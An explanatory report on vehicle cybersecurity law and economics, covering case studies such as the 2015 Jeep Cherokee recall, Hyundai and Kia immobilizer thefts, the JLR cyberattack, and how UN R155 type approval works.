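# Legal and Standards Frameworks for Securing Connected and Automated Vehicles and Their Data

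## What has to be secured and what the law can act on

A connected vehicle is a road vehicle that exchanges data with computers outside it, usually over the mobile network. An automated vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task for a sustained period, at least under set conditions. Many connected cars need a human driver at all times. Vehicles with an ADS are nearly always connected, because their operators want to monitor them and update their software.

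Vehicle cybersecurity law requires companies, and sometimes public authorities and owners, to protect connected and automated vehicles and their data against attack. It draws on vehicle safety law, which deals with crashes, and on data protection law, which deals with personal information. Engineering standards supply much of the technical detail. All of these rules address vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in hardware, software or services that an attacker could use.

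### The vehicle as a network

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that control systems such as the engine, brakes, steering, locks and airbags. They exchange messages over shared internal wiring, most commonly the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which was designed for a closed system. Every unit on a stretch of the bus receives every message, and the basic protocol includes no proof of who sent it, so anyone who can put messages on the bus can impersonate the unit that normally sends the braking command. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025), a study of threats to connected vehicles and 16 relevant standards and regulations, reports that attackers have gained this access through Bluetooth, the diagnostic port that workshops use and the car's own mobile connection.

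The telematics unit connects the car to the mobile network, and the infotainment system handles music, maps and the driver's phone. The backend consists of the servers that exchange data and commands with vehicles and their apps. When an owner taps "unlock" on a phone, the app sends a request to the backend, which checks the account and sends a command over the mobile network to the telematics unit, which passes it to the control unit for the locks. An attacker who takes over any link in that chain can open the door. Over-the-air updates, the software changes that a manufacturer sends to the vehicle wirelessly, travel by much the same route.

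The network extends further than the owner is likely to notice. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) includes in its map of the network outside services for charging, parking, traffic management, fleet management and car rental, as well as dealers and insurers. It also includes the tools manufacturers and suppliers use to build and test software, which matter because a tampered build tool could put hostile code into a genuine update. The network also carries V2X, which is direct messaging between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment, such as a warning that a car ahead has braked hard.

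| What flows | Between whom | What an attacker could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving commands | Control units, over the internal bus | Brake or accelerate, or stop the driver from doing so |
| Remote commands | Phone app, backend, telematics unit | Unlock, start or locate the car |
| Software | Manufacturer and suppliers to the vehicle | Install code that survives a restart |
| Location and driving behaviour | Vehicle to backend, sometimes on to insurers or fleet managers | Follow a person's movements |
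| Camera images and other sensor readings | Sensors to driving software, sometimes on to the backend | Mislead the vehicle, or watch the people in and around it |
| Diagnostics | Vehicle to workshop or manufacturer | Study the car's faults, or use the diagnostic port as a way in |
| V2X messages | Vehicles and roadside equipment | Send false warnings |

Software is the flow to worry about most, since whoever controls it can change how the vehicle handles all the others.

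### Four kinds of harm

Most discussions start with crashes, which an attacker can cause without accessing the network. Hegyi and Erdődi describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers put small stickers on a road sign and a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, accelerated to 85 miles an hour in a 35 zone. The camera worked, but the driving software misread the sign, which is not a software flaw in the ordinary sense.

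Stealing a vehicle takes less ingenuity, because a thief can use the same command the owner uses to unlock the doors and start the engine, or forge the signal from the wireless key.

The standard example of privacy loss is Volkswagen. In December 2024 it emerged that data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda cars had been open to anyone on the internet for months. *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* (Delaryd, 2026) reports that the data included precise GPS positions and owners' email addresses, telephone numbers and home addresses. The weakness was in a cloud service that collected data from cars on the road, so nobody needed to touch a car to get the data, and tests of the cars' brakes and internal networks would not have found the problem. A group of ethical hackers found it after a whistleblower's tip, and press reports said the company closed the gap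 before anyone misused the data.

The remaining harm is the disruption of many vehicles at once. A backend that can send a command to one car can send it to all of them, and several manufacturers often rely on the same outside service. Forrester's *Vehicle Security* (2023) describes a flaw in SiriusXM's connected-car service, which serves many brands, and a set of flaws in telematics interfaces that affected 16 manufacturers. In 2026 researchers showed that they could tamper remotely with the cloud login systems behind rentable car chargers, shared e-bikes and e-scooters, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief UK. Researchers looking for flaws found these, so the cases show what was possible but give little evidence of how often criminals try it. Disruption is also the harm that existing law fits worst. One car that won't start injures nobody and only inconveniences its owner. A hundred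 thousand of them in one city on the same morning would be an emergency, and neither crash rules nor privacy rules are designed for that.

### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

Researchers had been sending their own messages over cars' CAN buses since 2010. The usual objection was that an attacker would need close physical access to the vehicle, and anyone with that access could cut the brake lines instead. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, set out to answer this with an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

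The two researchers got in through Uconnect, the infotainment system. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that some Uconnect systems appeared to have services listening on Sprint's mobile network, so an attacker with access to that network could reach the car remotely. From the infotainment system the researchers moved into the car's other internal networks until they could send messages on the CAN bus that the control units acted on. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounts that, during a test drive with a journalist at the wheel, they cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

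Later accounts often credit the researchers with control of the steering and accelerator as well, but their own summary claims only "physical control of some aspects of the vehicle". CERT/CC added that the cars' safety systems made such an attack harder but not impossible. Even on the narrower claim, a flaw in the entertainment system had allowed the brakes to be disabled. The car lacked an adequate barrier between the two systems. A regulator who tested only the brakes would have found nothing wrong, because the brakes themselves had no defect.

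The researchers had told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA), in advance, and FCA had a fix ready. eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* reports that FCA at first left owners to download the fix from a website or ask a dealer to install it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, received the researchers' report on 20 July 2015. Three days later FCA filed a safety recall for about 1.4 million vehicles of model years 2013 to 2015. NHTSA listed the recall under its heading for radios, tape decks and CD players.

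FCA was cautious in public, saying it knew of no injuries, complaints or accidents from the flaw, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, was blunter because the law prescribes what such a letter must cover. In it, FCA said it had decided that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists".

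In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), FCA counted 537,305 repaired vehicles (38%) in October 2015 and 1,134,759 (80%) in July 2016. By July 2017, it had counted 1,397,612 of 1,416,832, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). That is a very good result for a recall, but a year after the recall began, FCA still had no record of a repair for some 280,000 vehicles with a publicly documented flaw.

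### Where the reported flaws are

*Mapping the landscape of software vulnerabilities in connected vehicles* gives a wider view than the Jeep case, which involved one flaw in one car. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron, Magnus Almgren, Jennifer Horkoff and Christian Berger, of the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, published it in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026. They took automotive entries for January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database, the main public register of software flaws, checked them against other security sources and arrived at 413 vulnerabilities. They classified each by the type of software affected, its severity and the stage of development at which the mistake arose, then compared the results with earlier research on 2010 to 2019.

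External applications (the apps, websites and cloud services around the car) accounted for the largest share of the flaws, at 36.2%. Chips and embedded software followed with 23.5% and telematics with 14.8%, according to Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*. The largest group of mistakes was made in coding, and the next largest in design. About 45% of the flaws were rated high severity. The share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the earlier period, according to the university's announcement, as reported by Nordqvist (2026) in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. Some of the weaknesses were very simple, and Basu mentioned passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

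A fall in reports of flaws in chips and embedded software explains only part of the shift toward external applications. Basu and Staron's 2025 study, a forerunner of the review, gives yearly counts from the same database. Chips and embedded software accounted for about 900 of some 1,130 flaws from 2018 to 2021, partly because of a burst of reports in 2019 about Qualcomm chips. From 2022 to September 2024 they accounted for only 118 of 530. That drop alone would have raised the share of any other category, but external applications also grew in absolute terms, from 64 flaws in the first period (16 a year) to 168 in the second (about 61 a year).

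The later review covers the same months but counts 413 rather than 530. Such totals depend on what researchers treat as automotive. The 2025 study used a keyword search and then a manual check, which excluded, for instance, an entry in which an application served as the "vehicle" for an attack. Other collections give different results. In one quarter of 2026, the security company PCA found that the most common entry route was in-vehicle Ethernet, a newer kind of internal wiring, with 25% of the vulnerabilities it tracked, SecurityBrief UK reported. Outside services need rules of their own, but a rule-maker shouldn't conclude from these figures that the inside of the car has become safe.

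These figures count reported weaknesses, not hacked cars, and an attacker still needs the right access and conditions to exploit one. Only 17 automotive flaws from the review's period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In a second part of the review, the team scanned 20 open-source projects and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made components that programmers reuse). However, a vulnerable library may never reach a car, or may reach one in a form that nobody can exploit.

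The register could also err in the other direction by understating server flaws, the category that the review found to be the largest. A company can often fix a flaw in its own server in one place, without telling anyone or requiring customers to do anything, so such flaws frequently never get a database entry.

### Three legal tools, and whom they can bind

Criminal law can punish attackers only if the police can find them. The rest of the law has to act on the people who build, run and own the systems, and it has three main tools.

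One point at which the law can act is before a vehicle is sold. Either a public authority examines and approves the design, or the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. UN R155, the United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, relies on prior approval where a state or the EU applies it. An authority that can refuse approval can keep a vehicle off the market, which gives the manufacturer a reason to comply. But examiners can only look for attacks that are known at the time.

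Duties after sale include watching for new flaws, warning owners, sending updates and recalling vehicles. A safety-related defect triggered such a duty in the Jeep recall. The Volkswagen leak would have been hard to treat as a safety-related defect, because the exposed data could not have been used to crash a car. Data protection law, which in the EU means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), fits the leak better.

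The remaining tool is compensation after harm, chiefly through product liability, the duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. It requires no inspectors, but victims must show a loss and trace it to the defect. That is difficult when an attacker has hidden the evidence, or when the harm is that a stranger has learned where someone sleeps. Owners did sue over the Jeep flaw, though FCA knew of no injury from it.

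Much of the existing guidance uses none of these tools. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance, for example, is voluntary. Hegyi and Erdődi compared 16 standards and regulations and count only a few as legally binding, most notably UN R155, its companion UN R156 on software updates, the GDPR and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products but excludes type-approved vehicles. They also found that no single text covered every kind of threat.

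The manufacturer is the obvious party to bind by law because it builds the vehicle, is legally responsible for it, chooses the architecture, controls the updates and usually runs the backend. Its suppliers make the telematics units, the chips and much of the code, but many standards put no direct obligation on them. Hegyi and Erdődi observe that enforcement therefore depends on how much leverage the manufacturer has. It may have little over a chip company that sells to half the industry. The Gothenburg team found that chip makers differ in how well they protect their products and how openly they report flaws.

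Service operators, which run charging networks, fleet systems and insurance schemes, can endanger a car even if they had no part in building it. In 2015, researchers at UC San Diego controlled a Corvette's wipers and brakes by sending text messages to a plug-in device of the kind that insurers hand out. Road authorities own the roadside equipment that sends V2X messages, and as public bodies they are influenced more by budgets and ministers than by the market.

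Owners can also install updates, choose a decent password and disconnect the previous owner's phone from a second-hand car. Basu asks them to do their part but told Öz that the main responsibility rests with manufacturers and their suppliers. The Jeep recall is evidence for her view, because owners could download a fix beforehand and it still took the recall, letters and two years to repair nearly all of the cars.

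## Why manufacturers may spend too little on security

The usual case for regulating manufacturers is that they would otherwise spend too little on security. To economists, spending is too low if another dollar on security would prevent more than a dollar of harm, including harm to people outside the company. Manufacturers are in the best position to secure their cars, but that alone doesn't justify a law. They already lose money and customers when an attack succeeds, and a rule that required only what they would do anyway would just add paperwork.

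The argument that manufacturers spend too little on security comes from security economics, a field that took shape around 2000. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore reviewed the field's early results and concluded that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. They wrote that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail. Applied to cars, the argument has several premises, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

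### Harm to people who never bought the car

External harm is harm from a product that falls on people other than its maker and buyer. If an attacker disables a car's brakes, the car may hit a cyclist who had no say in choosing it. A buyer deciding whether to pay $200 more for better security will think about their own safety and probably not the cyclist's, so the manufacturer earns nothing by protecting the cyclist. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's example that people might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website.

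Car buyers have a selfish reason to want secure brakes, because brake failure endangers the people inside the car at least as much as a cyclist outside it. Recalls and product liability also pass some of the cost of external harm back to manufacturers. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to underspend on preventing crashes than on preventing the disruption of a whole city's traffic, where nearly all the harm falls on people who don't own the affected cars.

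A manufacturer that doesn't suffer the harm might also have a large security budget and use it badly, as Anderson and Moore's comparison of banks suggests. American banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

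### Security that buyers cannot see

Buyers who want a secure car have trouble telling which cars are secure. The economist George Akerlof illustrated the general problem with used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only the lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000.

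Anderson and Moore argue that software markets work the same way. Sellers can claim what they like about security, and buyers have no reason to believe them. A car shopper can try the seats and look up the crash rating but can't inspect the backend, so a manufacturer that spends more on security raises its costs but can't raise its price. The problem is in one respect worse for software than for used cars, because the seller often doesn't know how secure the product is either. Requiring manufacturers to tell buyers the truth about security won't help much if they don't know it themselves.

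Buyers can get some information about security that they cannot judge for themselves. Insurers' researchers publish theft losses by model, and security researchers publish flaws. Anderson and Moore cite work showing that public disclosure made software companies release fixes faster, although the number of attacks also rose. They also describe firms that buy newly discovered vulnerabilities, since the cost of finding a flaw is a reasonable measure of how hard a product is to break. For cars, such information is most useful when the harm is common enough to count. Theft regularly leads to insurance claims, but researchers carried out most known remote attacks on cars, and those attacks produced no claims.

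### Paying now for harm that comes later

Security work takes money and time before launch, but the harm it prevents may come ten years later or never. Anderson and Moore observe that customers generally reward companies for new features and for being first to market, so in many markets it is rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A manager who cuts a month of testing gets credit for the saving and may have changed jobs by the time anyone finds a flaw that the testing would have caught.

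Delaying security work isn't always a mistake. Nobody can foresee every flaw, and if a manufacturer can repair flaws cheaply with over-the-air updates, waiting to see which ones matter may cost society less than trying to remove them all in advance. This is true only if the car can receive the update and software can fix the flaw without new hardware.

### Many suppliers and one fleet

Anderson and Moore describe a hypothetical medieval city where each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city's safety under siege depends on the laziest family. A car with a telematics unit from one supplier and an infotainment system from another has a similar problem. A careful supplier gains little if attackers can get in through another company's component, and after an attack each company can blame the others.

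Unlike the city, a car has a manufacturer that chooses the suppliers and can write their contracts. The manufacturer can demand evidence of testing and drop a supplier that fails to provide it. This answers the objection about split responsibility when the manufacturer has leverage over its suppliers and cares enough to use it. Whether it cares depends on how much of the harm it expects to bear, so split responsibility adds less to the argument than it seems to.

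All the cars in a fleet can also share one software flaw, which an attacker could exploit in all of them in one day. Worn brakes, by contrast, fail one car at a time, and an insurer can predict roughly how many will fail in a year. Anderson and Moore explain that insurers charge more to cover losses that arrive together, so firms buy too little insurance and invest too little in security. They doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made software companies pay for their products' failures.

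Scale also helps the defender. A manufacturer can spread the cost of one good design or fix over a million cars, and its board should worry more about a threat to the whole fleet than about a threat to a few cars. A shared flaw therefore raises the stakes but does not by itself give the manufacturer a reason to neglect security. The manufacturer has such a reason when the possible loss is more than it could ever pay, because other people bear any harm beyond the point of bankruptcy.

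### A worked example

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a simple model of how much a firm should spend on security. The firm faces a possible loss L and a vulnerability v, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and chooses an amount z to spend. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the probability of a breach, that each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that no finite amount brings it to zero.

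The formula v/(1 + az) fits those assumptions, where a measures how effective the spending is. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack is certain, v is 0.4, the loss from a breach is $1 billion, and a is 1 per $10 million spent. With no spending, the expected loss is $400 million. The first $10 million cuts the probability of a breach from 40% to 20%, the next $10 million cuts it to about 13%, and each further $10 million cuts it by less.

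The manufacturer wants to minimize the sum of its spending and expected loss, z + vL/(1 + az). It should stop spending when the last dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar, which happens when (1 + az)² = avL. If it bears the whole $1 billion loss, avL is 40 and 1 + az is about 6.3, so it spends about $53 million and the remaining risk is 0.4/6.3, or 6.3%. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, $100 million, avL is 4, so it spends $10 million and leaves a 20% risk.

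| Share of the loss the manufacturer bears | It spends | Remaining risk | Total expected cost to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $53 million | 6.3% | $116 million |
| Half | $35 million | 8.9% | $124 million |
| A tenth | $10 million | 20% | $210 million |
| A fortieth | Nothing | 40% | $400 million |

The manufacturer that bears a tenth of the loss has an expected cost of $30 million, including $10 million of security spending, and spending more would raise that total. The other $180 million of expected loss falls on people who have no part in the decision. With these numbers, at least, a rule-maker who made the manufacturer bear half the loss would get most of the benefit of making it bear all of it.

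Even the manufacturer that bears the whole loss leaves a 6.3% chance of a successful attack, so a breach doesn't prove that a company spent too little. Gordon and Loeb's model therefore doesn't support the suggestion in their introduction that many firms invest too little. They based it on a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected breaches within a year, with average losses of over $2 million among those that gave figures. A small budget doesn't prove neglect either. For two broad classes of breach formula, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, and here $53 million is only 13% of it. Other theorists have since relaxed one of their conditions and got figures of up to 100%, so the 37% limit is unsuitable as a rule of thumb in regulation.

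Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out some of what matters most for cars. It covers a single period, so it can't represent costs that come before the harm. It also excludes catastrophic losses, which might include those from an attack on a whole fleet. And it treats the threat as fixed, although real attackers choose their targets. If better security at one manufacturer merely sends thieves to another's cars, manufacturers may spend too much, as some economic models of targeted attacks predict.

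### Hyundai and Kia's missing immobilizers

An engine immobilizer stops the engine from starting unless the key carries the right electronic code. Other carmakers selling in the US had been fitting immobilizers for years while the sister companies Hyundai and Kia still left them out of many cheaper models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported in *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022) that immobilizers were standard on 62% of other manufacturers' models in model year 2000 and 96% in 2015. For Hyundai and Kia, the 2015 figure was 26%. These are shares of models, though state officials later quoted them as shares of cars sold.

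For most of a decade the gap did no visible damage. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2025) analyses insurance claims for cars of model years 2011 to 2022. It shows theft claims for Hyundai and Kia close to the national average until 2020, so a buyer who checked theft statistics in 2015 would have found nothing to worry about. Then thieves posted videos showing how to start the cars with a screwdriver and a USB cable. Among the cars most at risk, theft claims in some months exceeded 37 per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year), compared with fewer than 3 for all manufacturers together.

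*Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2025) reports that thefts of Hyundais and Kias in Minneapolis rose by 836% from 2021 to 2022. It links the 2022 thefts to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 motor vehicle accidents. Some of those crimes might have happened with other stolen cars, but the victims were often people who had never bought a Hyundai or a Kia. *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles* (Dura, 2025) reports that one speaker at the news conference on the settlement was a woman whose mother died when a stolen Kia hit her parents' vehicle. Whether the companies owe such victims compensation is for the courts to decide.

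In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update. Once the driver locked the doors with the key fob, the updated car would start only with a key in the ignition. In IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, a senior official of the data institute calls the update "extremely effective". But the states alleged that thieves could bypass it and often did, and Dura describes a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix.

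The institute's 2025 figures help explain both views. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than cars without the update, after adjustment for factors such as location and the driver's age. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in but failed to start the car. That is a large reduction in thefts, but the updated cars' theft rate was still well above the national average. Low take-up was the larger weakness. By December 2024, after 22 months, about 2.6 million of 6.5 million eligible cars (40%) had the update. Some of the rest may have been off the road, but FCA's recall of the Jeep and its other affected models had reached 80% after one year.

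Hyundai and Kia settled with 35 states in December 2025, agreeing to fit immobilizers to all future cars sold in the United States and to offer owners a free zinc-reinforced sleeve that keeps thieves out of the ignition. They will also pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves damaged, and another $4.5 million towards the states' costs. The companies estimated that fitting the sleeve to every eligible car could cost more than $500 million, or about $55 for each of the roughly 9 million eligible cars that Dura reports. The actual cost will be lower if many owners miss the one-year window for an appointment, which seems likely given the record of the software update.

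The case supports much of the argument, since buyers could not see the weakness, the harm came late, and much of it fell on third parties. But nearly all other manufacturers in the US market fitted immobilizers despite facing the same incentives. Weak incentives allowed manufacturers to leave the part out but did not force them to. A rule would have mattered most for the manufacturers that lagged behind.

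### The same cars in Canada

Hyundai and Kia fitted immobilizers to the same models in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). Insurance-Canada.ca's *Plan To Install Vehicle Immobilizers In All New Automobiles* (2007) reports that Canada's theft-protection standard has required an immobilizer in nearly all new cars and light trucks since 1 September 2007, and that Hyundai was among the companies that announced in July 2007 that they would equip their 2008 models for Canada.

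The Canadian government justified the rule on safety grounds. Transport Canada (2007), the federal transport department, cited a study which found that thefts by young offenders led to an average of 27 deaths and 117 serious injuries a year. According to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Motor Vehicle Safety Regulations (Theft Protection)* (2025), the government had first sought a voluntary agreement, but talks failed in 2002 because some manufacturers were reluctant to accept the proposed requirements. When the Government of Canada (2005) announced the rule, manufacturers were already fitting immobilizers to about 80% of new vehicles without being required to, so the rule was aimed at the remaining fifth.

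US federal law took a softer approach, requiring manufacturers to mark the parts of certain vehicles. A manufacturer can get an exemption by fitting an effective immobilizer, but only for one model line a year, so there was little incentive to fit one in every model. Hyundai and Kia told critics in 2022 that their cars met federal safety standards. The states alleged that they did not, and the settlement resolved the dispute without a trial.

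Comparing the same models in the two countries shows that the companies knew how to fit immobilizers, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the law. Minnesota's attorney general said the companies also installed them in Mexico, and countries differ in crime, insurance and customers' tastes as well as in regulation.

Vehicle theft in Canada nevertheless rose from 2021, although new cars had carried immobilizers for well over a decade. Thieves had switched to devices that program a new key through the diagnostic port, imitate a key, or relay the signal from the owner's key to the car. In December 2025 Transport Canada proposed replacing the immobilizer standards it relied on, one of which dated from 1998, with versions that list such tools. It expected the change to cost about 45 companies a total of 800,000 Canadian dollars, all for documentation, because manufacturers already exceeded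 the standards. The proposal would not require companies to test against every listed tool, and some of those consulted said the immobilizer standards would not much reduce theft by organised crime.

### From stolen cars to remote attacks

The thefts involved cars from two large companies that left out a well-understood protection in a country that didn't require it, while fitting it in one that did. This is good evidence that concern for reputation alone doesn't always lead manufacturers to secure their cars.

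Car thefts that people learned from videos and carried out with a USB cable are poor evidence about how often remote attacks happen or how much damage they would do. The thieves had to break into each car in person, and most of them wanted a joyride. An attacker who takes over a backend could reach thousands of cars from another country, but would need far more skill. A manufacturer might take a threat of that size more seriously than it took car theft, or less seriously, because it faces no embarrassing monthly claims figures.

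The immobilizer requirement is also an imperfect model for cybersecurity rules. It is easy to write and enforce because a regulator can check for the part by looking at the car, but no single part makes a telematics unit or a backend secure. Transport Canada left cybersecurity requirements out of its 2025 proposal as beyond its scope. The Canadian case is therefore a fair argument for binding rules, but it is much less useful for deciding what a cybersecurity rule should contain.

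### What an attack costs the manufacturer

Manufacturers do bear some of the harm. FCA had to recall the Jeep although it knew of no injury from the flaw. The repair programme could cost Hyundai and Kia more than $500 million, even though it came years late. California's attorney general said that the resale value of the affected cars had plummeted. Owners bear that loss first, but some of it should reach the manufacturer, because buyers will pay less for a new car if they expect it to lose value quickly.

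Insurers push in the same direction. In Wisconsin, one of the first states affected, their payments on Hyundai and Kia thefts per insured vehicle year rose to more than 30 times the 2019 level. Insurers can raise premiums on models that thieves favour, and their research bodies publicly name those models. But in Canada they have also wanted legislation. The Insurance Bureau of Canada welcomed the 2025 proposal, as Insurance Portal reports, and neither insurers' nor manufacturers' associations supported another attempt at a voluntary agreement. Insurers' support for a rule suggests that premiums alone may not get them the security they want.

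A more direct test would compare what manufacturers spend on security with the losses that spending prevents. The public evidence is all indirect, covering how common immobilizers are and how many thefts appear in claims, but not how much manufacturers spend or how well they use the money.

The best evidence that attacks hurt manufacturers themselves comes from a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which stopped production at the carmaker's UK factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of such incidents, put the damage to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* gives the Centre's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack* reports that more than half would fall on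 JLR through lost production, lower sales and recovery costs.

Production returned to normal only in mid-November, and JLR (2026) reported that revenue in the last three months of 2025 was down 39% on the year before, with a loss of £310 million before tax and exceptional items. Over the year to March 2026, revenue fell 20.9% to £22.9 billion and profit on the same measure was only £14 million (JLR, 2026). The company also blamed US tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the end of older Jaguar models, so the attack accounts for only part of the fall.

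A company that stands to lose that much has a strong reason to protect its factories. But the attack hit JLR's own systems and assembly lines, not cars on the road. A stopped factory costs the manufacturer money every day, while a leak of drivers' locations may cost it very little, so the same company could sensibly protect its factories well and its customers' data badly. In the worked example, a manufacturer that bears half the loss spends about two-thirds of the ideal amount on security.

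Even in this case, a large part of the cost fell on others. About 5,000 other organisations suffered, many of them in the supply chain. In late September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) described a backlog of supplier payments that the company was still working to clear. The British government guaranteed a loan to JLR and, as teiss explains, would cover most of it if the company failed to repay. This may have been sensible in an emergency, but if large manufacturers come to expect such help, they will count on bearing a smaller share of the next loss and have less reason to prevent it.

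## Choosing who checks a vehicle before it is sold

Hyundai and Kia left out a part that buyers could not see, and in the United States no authority had to check for it before the cars went on sale. A government that wants such checks has to decide who does them and whether they happen before or after the sale. For cybersecurity, most governments have extended the system they already used for brakes, lights and crash protection.

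The EU, the UK and Japan use type approval, in which a public authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and NHTSA checks afterwards. China also requires certification before sale, and its cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, lists tests that the vehicle must undergo.

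| | Type approval under UN R155 | US self-certification | China's GB 44495-2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that a design may go on sale | An approval authority | The manufacturer | China's compulsory certification system |
| Cybersecurity rules | Processes and goals; the manufacturer chooses most measures | Voluntary guidance | Processes, plus specific technical requirements |
| Tests before sale | A sample, by methods each authority chooses | None required | A prescribed list |
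| Likely failure | Good paperwork, lenient authorities | Nobody looks until something goes wrong | The car passes the listed tests and fails to others |

### How a UN R155 approval works

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments write common vehicle regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply one of these regulations accept each other's approvals under it. A car approved in the Netherlands carries a circled E4, and the other countries don't examine it again.

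Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs an approval for each type of vehicle and a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the organisation and processes it uses to handle security risk over a vehicle's life. To get the certificate, the manufacturer submits documents describing the system and signs a declaration that the processes exist and will continue. The approval authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation that works for it), then audits the processes.

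The processes must cover development, production and the period after production, until no vehicle of the type is in use. The manufacturer has to show how it identifies and rates risks, tests its vehicles, keeps its risk assessments current, and detects and responds to attacks. It must deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that its staff interview people as well as read documents, and that this differs greatly from how they apply conventional vehicle regulations.

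The certificate lasts for at most three years. The authority that issued it can check the manufacturer at any time and must withdraw it if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. A manufacturer that loses its certificate may also lose the approvals of every vehicle type that depends on it. This is a much bigger threat than a fine, but possibly too big to be credible, because a large manufacturer knows that the authority may hesitate to stop its sales over a few missing procedures.

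Suppliers do not get their own certificate. The manufacturer must gather information from them and show that it manages the risks they bring. The Vehicle Certification Agency expects it to do this partly through contracts, and warns suppliers that different manufacturers may demand different things. The requirement gives the manufacturer a little more leverage over a reluctant chip company, because the manufacturer could lose the approval if evidence is missing.

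The manufacturer then applies for approval of a vehicle type, a group of vehicles with the same designation and essentially the same electronic architecture and outside connections. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the type, including its interactions with outside systems. The agency notes that the requirements closely match ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's engineering standard, though the regulation does not require manufacturers to follow that standard.

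The assessment must consider every threat in Part A of the regulation's Annex 5. The list falls into seven groups: backend servers, communication channels, update procedures, human mistakes, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses in design or components. Many of its examples have happened in practice, such as accidental exposure of data on a server, as at Volkswagen, and attacks through a device in the diagnostic port, as with the Corvette in 2015. The list also covers forged messages on the CAN bus, unneeded network ports left open, and leftover developer passwords.

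After identifying the risks, the manufacturer has to apply the countermeasures that Annex 5 links to them, or another suitable one if a listed countermeasure is irrelevant or insufficient. The regulation's main text sets few technical requirements. It requires manufacturers to use cryptography that follows consensus standards or to justify an exception. It doesn't require them to separate the entertainment system from the brakes, the barrier that the Jeep lacked, but a good risk assessment should lead them to do so.

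Some of the evidence goes to the authority as a formal package, and the rest can stay with the manufacturer as long as inspectors can see it. Both parts must remain available for at least ten years after production ends. Manufacturers and suppliers can ask for confidentiality but can't cite trade secrets to withhold what the authority needs.

The authority checks the documents, then it or its technical service tests an actual vehicle to see whether it has the documented measures. Either can test alone or with the manufacturer. They test only a sample, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high in its own assessment.

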